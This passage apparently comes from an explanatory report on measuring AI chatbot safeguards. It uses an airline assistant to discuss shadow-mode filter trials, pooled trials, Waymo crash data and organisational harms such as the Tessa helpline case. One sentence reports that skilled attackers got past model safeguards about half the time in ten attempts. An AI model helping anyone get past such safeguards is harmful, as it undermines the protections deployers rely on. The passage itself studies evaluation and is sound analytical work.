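Running the filter in shadow mode for some passengers can shorten the trial. The filter checks every conversation but blocks only for a random half of the passengers. When it finds nothing to block, both halves get the same treatment, so staff need to follow up only the flagged conversations.

Suppose the filter, like the flagging tool in the monitoring example, flags 1,000 conversations a month, including six of the ten serious errors. On average, three of the six would fall in the silent half. If blocking always prevents the harm, no errors would get through in the other half. The trial would then need a little under three months to have an 80% chance of a clear result, compared with about six months if it counted errors in all conversations. Staff would read 1,000 conversations a month instead of 100,000.

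The same trial would also measure the harm the filter does. About 994 of the 1,000 flags would be false alarms. Half of the wrongly flagged passengers would be refused an answer and half would get one, so the airline could compare how many in each half missed a deadline.

The ethical objection is that the airline would knowingly send replies that its own filter had marked as dangerous. The airline has a good defence when the danger is a wrong fare rule, because with so many false alarms nobody knows in advance whether blocking does more good than harm. Medical researchers randomise patients under similar uncertainty. Staff could also read the flagged replies the next day, correct any errors and honour whatever the assistant had promised. The airline would then prevent most of the harm and still count how much there would have been.

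This defence doesn't hold when a correction would come too late. If the filter detects another passenger's booking details, or a message from someone who may be suicidal, it should act for every passenger. Passengers can't consent to a trial they don't know about, so the airline should say on the chat page that it is testing its safety checks, and let anyone who would rather not take part talk to a member of staff instead.

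A deployer can also run a filter for all users without letting it block anything, to measure its mistakes. DoorDash sent every picture through an outside image filter for two weeks, and staff then reviewed the flagged pictures and a sample of the rest. Pereira reports that the company rejected the filter because it raised too many false alarms. Such a test is less risky when the filter is new, because customers lose no protection they already had. But because the filter never blocks anything, the test can't show how much harm blocking would prevent.

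### Pooling across deployers

Ten airlines of the same size could together finish the nine-month trial in about four weeks. Each would randomise its own passengers, so that differences between airlines didn't distort the comparison, and all ten would use the same definition of a serious error. Each could report just the number of conversations and errors in each of its two groups, without sharing any messages.

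The pooled result would be an average, so it might not hold for every airline. A filter that compares replies with the fare rules could work well at an airline with up-to-date documents and fail at one whose folder still contains last year's rules.

The ten would also have to agree at the start to publish the result even if the filter does nothing, because that finding would be just as useful to the next buyer but much less welcome to the seller. Airlines with high error rates would have a reason not to take part. A company that supplies filters to thousands of customers could organise such a trial most easily, but somebody else should analyse the data.

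Pooling also raises an ethical question, because passengers in the trial take a risk mostly for the benefit of later customers. But ten airlines that each install an untested filter are also experimenting on their passengers, without learning whether it works. A trial should at least have an outside ethics review and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

### What driverless cars can measure

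The data on driverless taxis are a good example of evidence on harm. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, whoever was at fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

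The comparison has a measure of use (miles), a human baseline, and an outcome that is itself a harm, all of which deployers of chatbots seldom have. Injury crashes are also much harder to overlook than a chatbot giving the wrong refund deadline, and the company reports its crashes to federal authorities.

Waymo did the analysis itself and didn't randomise anything, so the human baseline could be somewhat inaccurate. But it would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole gap. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, a 95% reduction. Those figures would mean its cars had only about three such crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

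Outside researchers found a smaller advantage when they studied an earlier fleet and a broader range of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but its rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data covers only urban roads the company had mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

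Waymo's figures compare its whole system with human drivers, so they don't show which of its safety measures work. The airline couldn't use a similar comparison to choose a filter, but it could use one to find out whether passengers are better off with the assistant than with the call centre.

Besides its count of conversations, the airline would need to know how often its staff make mistakes. Experts could mark a sample of refund decisions by call-centre staff and by the assistant, without knowing which was which. If staff get 2% wrong and the assistant 1%, marking about 2,300 decisions from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes per decision, this would take about 230 hours. People with complicated cases may prefer to phone, so the airline would need to compare similar kinds of request, as Waymo compares the same areas.

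### Harms that start in the organisation

Critics of purely technical checks argue that many harms come from decisions that no test or filter examines. Tessa is a good example. It launched in February 2022 alongside a helpline with human staff. The staff voted to unionise in March 2023, and two weeks later NEDA told them that it would close the helpline and move its services to Tessa, though it denied that the union was the reason. Three days before Maxwell's evidence appeared, the union warned publicly that replacing trained people with a chatbot endangered people seeking help.

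After the helpline closed and Tessa was suspended, NEDA referred people looking for help to outside crisis services. A perfect filter would have stopped the dieting advice, but it wouldn't have given callers a trained person to talk to. As Reddy and Reddy describe them, several of Tessa's other failures were organisational too. Changes apparently went live without rigorous review, and users who showed signs of distress weren't passed to a human.

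Air Canada didn't pay Jake Moffatt even after its representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. A complaints team with authority to refund 650 dollars would have repaired the harm without any new technology. In the assurance trials, the problem with the document-labelling tool was that people didn't want it, which a filter couldn't have fixed.

Bengio and colleagues write that the effect of technical safeguards depends on the wider social and governance context.

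Partial protection can still be useful. The airline can install a refund cap this week, which limits the loss even if managers never fix the complaints process. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 update that imperfect safeguards can also protect better in combination, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If a filter misses 40% of wrong deadlines and reviewers miss half of those, only 20% get past both.

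That calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If both rely on the same outdated fare rules, they will miss the same errors. Reddy and Reddy admit a similar weakness in their repair, which used one model family to both write and judge the replies. Organisational failures, such as leaving nobody in charge of old documents, can weaken several checks at once.

Layers also protect better against honest mistakes than against persistent attackers, because a passenger with an ordinary question doesn't keep trying until the assistant gets it wrong. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time.

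On balance the reply is right about any single tool. A filter that stops half of the wrong deadlines is worth having if it doesn't block too many good answers. The critics' strongest point is that managers may respond to the filter by giving the assistant more work. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 refund decisions a month and gets 2% wrong, and a filter halves that rate. Reassured, managers move another 20,000 decisions a month from call-centre staff to the assistant. Its errors rise from 200 a month to 300, although the filter works as promised. Passengers as a whole are better off only if staff were getting more than 100 of those 20,000 decisions wrong, or more than one in 200.
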